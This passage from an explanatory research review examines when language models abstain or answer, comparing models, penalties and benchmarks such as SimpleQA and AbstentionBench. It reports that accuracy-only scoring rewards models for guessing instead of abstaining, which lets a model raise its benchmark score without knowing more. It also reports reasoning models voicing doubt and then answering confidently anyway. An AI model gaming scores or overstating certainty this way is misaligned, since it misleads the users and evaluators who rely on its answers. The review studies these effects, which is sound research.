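Surface cues often predicted delegation as well as the model's own record did, or better. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation were misleading, because they were linked to higher accuracy. For example, factual questions that ask for a number may look hard, and several models delegated them more often despite answering them more accurately than average.

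A question's real difficulty for a model can therefore differ from its apparent difficulty, which is how hard it looks from features such as length, technical symbols or an obscure topic. The two are usually correlated, so a model that responds only to apparent difficulty will still abstain more on harder questions overall. However, Akimitsu's irrelevant passages made economics problems harder without making them look harder to the models.

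How difficult a question looks may affect ordinary abstention even more than it affects delegation. Ackerman also tried a simpler game with no teammate, in which a model could pass or answer, gaining a point for a correct answer and losing one for a mistake. Decisions in this game followed apparent difficulty more closely than decisions in the Delegate Game did. They also seemed to follow the model's own uncertainty less closely, though that difference was not quite significant.

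Statements about confidence can have a similar effect. *Nudgeability* (2026) found that reasoning models' decisions to hand work to a tool tracked expressions of confidence or doubt rather than the models' ability to solve the problem unaided.

Controlling for apparent difficulty has the same drawback as controlling for confidence. A question may look hard because it is hard, and the model may abstain because it looks hard. The correlation of 0.3 excludes this effect, so it probably understates the total effect of real difficulty.

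To separate how hard a question looks from how likely the model is to get it right, a researcher could collect two kinds of questions: ones that look hard but that the model nearly always gets right, such as requests for exact dates it knows, and ones that look ordinary but that it usually gets wrong. If the model abstains more on the first kind, its abstention depends more on how hard a question looks than on its chance of being right.

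## Comparing models and training methods that differ in accuracy

When two models get identical questions and prompts, differences in format, subject or wording can't explain why one abstains less. But the questions may be easier for one model than for the other. The model that abstains less may know more, so that its confidence is more often above the threshold for answering, or it may have a lower threshold and answer when it is less sure, or both.

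Take three invented models that answer the same questions. Each is calibrated, and its confidence on any question is 20%, 50% or 90%.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions at 20%, 50% and 90% confidence | 50%, 30%, 20% | 20%, 30%, 50% | 50%, 30%, 20% |
| Abstention rate at 20%, 50% and 90% confidence | 80%, 30%, 5% | 80%, 30%, 5% | 45%, 15%, 2.5% |
| Forced accuracy | 43% | 64% | 43% |
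| Overall abstention rate | 50% | 27.5% | 27.5% |

B and C both abstain on 27.5% of the questions, compared with 50% for A. B abstains less than A because it is more accurate, and C because it answers more often when its confidence is low. A researcher can distinguish these causes by comparing abstention rates at equal confidence. A and B have the same rate at every confidence level, so they follow the same rule, while C's rate is lower throughout. For real models, the researcher should first convert each model's confidence to its measured accuracy at that confidence, since one model may be right 80% of the time at 80% confidence and another only 50%.

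Without confidence scores, the next best option is to compare the models on questions that both fail in repeated forced runs. Neither model knows these answers, so a gap in abstention can't come from one of them knowing more. It could come from a lower threshold for answering or from overconfidence, and this comparison doesn't separate the two. These questions are also more likely to have wrong answer keys, so the keys need checking first.

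### When guessing pays

A model's threshold should depend on how its answers are scored. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that ordinary scoring pushes it towards zero. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

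p − L(1 − p) = (1 + L)p − L

This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. (The scoring rule of Terven and colleagues gives the same thresholds, with the points on a different scale.)

Plain accuracy doesn't penalize wrong answers, so the confidence threshold for answering is zero and even a wild guess is worth making. Kalai and colleagues found that only one of ten influential benchmarks, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and the credit is minimal. Developers choose between models partly by their scores on such benchmarks. A new model could therefore score higher than the old one by guessing instead of abstaining, with no gain in knowledge.

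For example, Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, first with the standard prompt and then with a prompt that told them to make their best guess because only correct answers earn credit.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, standard | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, standard | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
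| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini scores slightly higher than o4-mini when both models have to guess, although o4-mini looks more knowledgeable with the standard prompt. Nearly all of the 61-point gap in abstention must therefore come from something other than knowledge. Even with the standard prompt, GPT-5-mini scores higher if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.08 points.

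GPT-5-mini also tended to decline the questions it was less likely to get right. When it was told to guess, the share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points and its accuracy rose by 5.8 points. It was therefore right on roughly 9% of the questions it had been declining, compared with 43% of those it had already been answering.

### Six models on the same questions

Kalai and colleagues also ran four larger models on SimpleQA. They report each model's score with no penalty and with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so the difference between the two scores is the share of wrong answers. The remaining share is questions the model did not answer. The shares in the table below are accurate to within about 2 points for these four models, because the published scores are rounded.

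| Model | Accuracy when told to guess | No answer, standard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 22% | 63% |
| o4-mini | 20% | 3% |

Across the six models, the correlation between accuracy and abstention is −0.50, the direction the difficulty explanation predicts. With so few models, though, it would have to be beyond about ±0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and leaving out GPT-5-mini weakens it to −0.06. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were within 4 points of each other in accuracy, yet Claude abstained about five times as often as GPT-5 and eight times as often as Grok 4.

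The models ran with default settings, and Kalai and colleagues warn that this was not a controlled comparison. But the accuracy figures come from a prompt that made guessing always worthwhile, so they are close to forced accuracy, which most leaderboards don't provide.

### Newer models on AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the factual recall benchmark by Jackson and colleagues, gives more recent figures. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for an error is 1. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, has the best accuracy (79%) and the best net score (67), so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and given no answer, or only a partial one, to the other 9%.

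The leaderboard also gives a "hallucination rate", the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers. Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest rate, 4%. Versions of Fable 5.2 have the three best net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so the two Gemini models score at most 64. With a hallucination rate of 4%, their accuracy can be at most about 66%, which means they left at least about a third of the questions without a full answer. Fable 5.2 was more accurate and abstained much less.

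Comparisons between older and newer models suggest the opposite. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate on the original version of the benchmark, which leaves only about 6% of the questions unanswered. The two versions of the benchmark have different questions, but this is unlikely to explain a fall in the hallucination rate from 88% to 4%. OpenAI's models changed in the same direction. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. If both models had been 60% accurate, the share of questions without a full answer would have risen from about 3% to about 20%. In the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, avoidance had almost disappeared by GPT-4, so some developers seem to have reversed that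 trend.

Very small models can also have low hallucination rates. On Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard for the original version, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that small probably knows few of these specialist facts, so it must have declined most of the questions. That fits the idea that weaker models abstain more, but it is one extreme case picked from a long list.

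This leaderboard has two problems as a test of whether more accurate models abstain less. First, its accuracy figure counts an abstention as a failure. A model that abstains on 40% of the questions can't score above 60%, so some negative correlation between accuracy and abstention is built in. Second, the hallucination rate depends on the model's knowledge as well as on its threshold. Models A and B in the invented example follow the same rule, but their hallucination rates would be 29% and 40%. The more accurate model looks worse because there are fewer questions it clearly can't answer, so a larger share of its failures are wrong answers given with fairly high confidence.

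### Telling a model about the penalty

If thresholds vary this much between models, one solution is to state the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt, so that every model has the same reason to abstain. Whether this works seems to depend on the questions and the model. Kalai and colleagues found that their four larger models nearly always abstained more on SimpleQA as the stated threshold rose. They still abstained too little, because with penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, and they would have scored zero by declining every question.

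Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found much weaker responses to stated penalties in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They tested 11 models on grade-school maths, medical exam questions (MedQA) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA), with penalties of up to 100. No model abstained on any of the 1,273 MedQA questions under any penalty, although the models answered 6% to 36% of them wrongly. A penalty of 100 implies a threshold of 99%. At that threshold, even the most accurate model would have had to abstain on at least about 5% of the questions if it were calibrated, using the threshold model's minimum of 1 − m/t.

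On GPQA, some of the same models did respond to the penalty. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% with a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-Chat's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that difficulty is an important reason for the contrast. The prompts and the number of options were the same in both sets, so answer format doesn't confound the comparison, but subject still does. Difficulty alone can't be enough to make a model abstain, since one model got 36% of the MedQA questions wrong and never abstained on them.

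### Training models with different penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues then included the penalty in training, and their results give the clearest evidence on how difficulty and the threshold combine. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a fixed negative score for a wrong answer. They trained copies of the same 4-billion-parameter model with different penalties, then gave each copy 16 attempts at each of the same 2,538 competition problems from the two hardest levels of MATH.

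The last two columns below give the number of problems that each copy declined in at least half of its attempts, and how often the copy with no penalty solved those problems.

| Penalty in training | Threshold | Abstention rate | Wrong answers | Problems usually declined | No-penalty copy's accuracy on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1% | 11.4% | | |
| 1 | 50% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 154 | 33.6% |
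| 2 | 67% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 200 | 41.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 321 | 54.8% |
| 10 | 91% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 878 | 75.2% |

The no-penalty copy solved 88.5% of all the problems but only 33.6% of the 154 that the penalty-1 copy usually declined, so difficulty had a large effect on which problems the models skipped. The penalty determined how many they skipped, since abstention rose from 0.1% to 34.4% on the same problems. As Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts, the no-penalty copy almost never answered "I don't know", even though its prompt offered that option.

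These figures avoid the regression to the mean that makes a model's failed questions look harder than they are. The penalised copies' abstentions determined which problems were selected, and the no-penalty copy's answers were used to measure their difficulty, so bad luck in one set of runs could not carry over into the other. However, the no-penalty copy is only a stand-in for the penalised copies, because training with a penalty may have changed which problems a model can solve as well as which ones it attempts.

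As the penalty rises, the model loses more correct answers for each error it avoids. The 154 problems contain about 35% of the no-penalty copy's errors and only 2% of its correct answers, while the 878 problems contain about 74% of its errors and 29% of its correct answers. If the 878 include all 321 problems that the penalty-5 copy declined, the no-penalty copy solved about 87% of the other 557. That is only slightly below its average for the whole set, but clearly below its 95.5% on the problems that the penalty-10 copy still attempted.

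### Equal thresholds without equal abstention

Two models with the same accuracy and the same threshold can still abstain at different rates. Mohamadi and colleagues trained another copy of the model to state its confidence along with its answer, and counted an answer as an abstention whenever the stated confidence was below the threshold for a given penalty. This copy was 88.7% accurate when it answered everything, almost the same as the no-penalty copy.

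| Threshold | Abstention, stated confidence | Abstention, trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3% | 6.1% |
| 67% | 13.2% | 8.2% |
| 83% | 13.3% | 13.0% |
| 91% | 54.7% | 34.4% |

The two methods nearly agree at thresholds of 50% and 83% but are 20 points apart at 91%. This is because hardly any of the stated confidences were between 67% and 83%, while about 41% were between 83% and 91%. Raising the threshold from 83% to 91% therefore ruled out many answers. Researchers who compare models at equal thresholds should use several thresholds and publish how each model's confidence is distributed.

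The same thing happens when one model is tested on two benchmarks. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter model on medical questions from MedMCQA and tested it on both MedMCQA and MedQA. Without a penalty, it was about equally accurate on both (50.1% on MedMCQA and 52.5% on MedQA).

| Penalty in training | Abstention, MedMCQA | Abstention, MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.2% | 24.4% |
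| 2 | 78.9% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 92.8% | 94.4% |

With a penalty of 1, the model abstained almost twice as often on MedMCQA. With a penalty of 5 it abstained slightly more on MedQA. The order depended on the threshold, as it did for the two invented datasets in the threshold model. A study that used only the penalty-1 model would report a large difference between the benchmarks, and one that used only the penalty-5 model would report almost none. (The questions also differ in form. A typical MedQA question is a clinical case of 114 words, compared with 11 words for MedMCQA, and the model had trained only on the short ones.)

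### Hard puzzles and a limit on reasoning

Mohamadi and colleagues tested difficulty with logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. They divided the puzzles into easy and hard by the complexity of the statements. With moderate penalties, the model abstained on 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones.

Part of that gap may come from the limit on response length. The model had 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) for each response, and before training about 90% of its attempts at hard puzzles ran past the limit, compared with 25% for easy ones. The prompt told the model to output "I don't know" if it could not reach a clear answer within about 4,000 tokens, and responses over the limit were penalized. Mohamadi and colleagues also read 44 of the abstentions and found that 59% mentioned time or effort, such as the puzzle taking too long. Harder puzzles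 need longer reasoning, so this is still an effect of difficulty, but it may come from the length limit rather than low confidence. A researcher could test this by raising the limit and seeing whether the model abstains less on hard puzzles.

Training alone also changed how often models abstained on the easy puzzles. Early in training, the model with a penalty of 10 declined 97% of them, but later it declined about 10%.

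### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

If training that rewards only correct answers lowers the threshold, models that have had more of it should abstain less. The best-known evidence for this comes from *AbstentionBench*, which covers 20 models and 20 datasets. *AbstentionBench* compared two of its reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from, which holds most other features constant. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. When they should have abstained, the reasoning versions did so 24% less on average than the ordinary models, even though their accuracy on maths and science had generally improved.

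Two pairs of models are not many, but other results in the study agree with them. For Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a copy after every stage of training, abstention became worse after the stage that rewarded correct answers to maths problems. Giving one of the reasoning models more room to reason raised its accuracy, while its abstention either stayed the same or declined. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working and then gave a definite answer anyway, which suggests that they had noticed a problem but had a low threshold for answering. (OpenAI's o1, another reasoning model, gave mixed results when it had more room to reason.)

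These results don't show how models treat hard questions, because most of the more than 35,000 questions on which *AbstentionBench* counts abstention as correct are unanswerable. For example, GSM8K-Abstain consists of grade-school maths problems, half of which have everything before the final question removed.

Higher accuracy goes with better abstention on some datasets and worse abstention on others, perhaps because questions can be unanswerable for different reasons. More accurate models were also better at abstaining on GSM8K-Abstain, but on FreshQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time, they abstained less often when they should have. Detecting that a maths problem lacks a number takes some of the same skills as solving one. On FreshQA, abstention is correct when the answer has changed since the models' training data ended, and a model that has learned the old answer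 well may simply give it.

Reasoning training nevertheless lowered abstention on the maths datasets while raising accuracy. A trend across different models therefore doesn't predict how abstention changes when training improves one model's accuracy, and researchers should state which of these they are measuring.

### The effect of training depends on the prompt

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, tested a 14-billion-parameter model on *AbstentionBench* before and after standard maths training. They used one prompt that invited abstention and one that didn't mention it. The training used worked solutions, then rewards for correct answers, and raised the model's average maths accuracy from 46.6% to 67.2%.

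The reported precision, recall and overall abstention rate together give the share of answerable questions that the model declined. For instance, before training and with the normal prompt, the model abstained on 19.9% of all questions, and 9.4% of those abstentions were on answerable questions. These mistaken abstentions were 1.9% of all questions, or about 3.5% of the answerable ones.

| Prompt and stage | Abstention when it should abstain | Abstention when it should answer |
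|---|---|---|
| Invites abstention, before training | 59.5% | about 9% |
| Invites abstention, after training | 49.9% | about 4% |
| Normal, before training | 38.7% | about 3.5% |
| Normal, after training | 45.2% | about 3% |

When the prompt invited the model to abstain, training appears to have damaged abstention, since the abstention rate on questions that call for it fell by 9.6 points. With the normal prompt, the same training raised that rate by 6.5 points. Li and colleagues argue that this kind of training can make a model lose its ability to abstain, but the trained model abstained less than the untrained model on these questions with only one of their two prompts.

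With the invitation, abstention fell on both kinds of question, as it would if the model had become more willing to answer in general. Youden's index (the last column), which is the first column minus the second, fell only from about 0.51 to 0.46. With the normal prompt it rose from about 0.35 to 0.42, so the model became better at telling the two kinds of question apart. The 24% drop in *AbstentionBench* is a drop in recall, which corresponds to the first column only. The study reports that F1 followed the same trend, but the abstention rate on answerable questions would show more directly how much of the drop is a general shift towards answering.

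### Wrong labels penalise the models that know more

These comparisons depend on the benchmark's labels for whether a model should abstain on each question. Li and colleagues audited the benchmark data as part of their study. The data is also worth auditing when using it to compare models of different ability, because wrong labels affect strong and weak models differently.

Suppose that 10% of the questions labelled unanswerable do have an answer. A strong model abstains on 80% of the truly unanswerable questions but on only 10% of the mislabelled ones, because it usually knows the answer. A weaker model abstains on 76% of the truly unanswerable questions and 60% of the mislabelled ones. Measured recall is then 73.0% for the strong model and 74.4% for the weaker one. The strong model recognises unanswerable questions better but scores lower, because the benchmark counts its correct answers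 to mislabelled questions as failures to abstain.

Labels can also go out of date. *AbstentionBench* treats a FreshQA question as unanswerable if the answer has changed since the latest training cutoff among the tested models. A model released a year later may have learned the new answer. Unless someone updates the labels, its correct answer will count as a failure to abstain, and newer models will seem to be getting worse at abstaining. Before concluding that the stronger model abstains too little, researchers should therefore read a sample, from each dataset, of the questions it answered that were labeled unanswerable.
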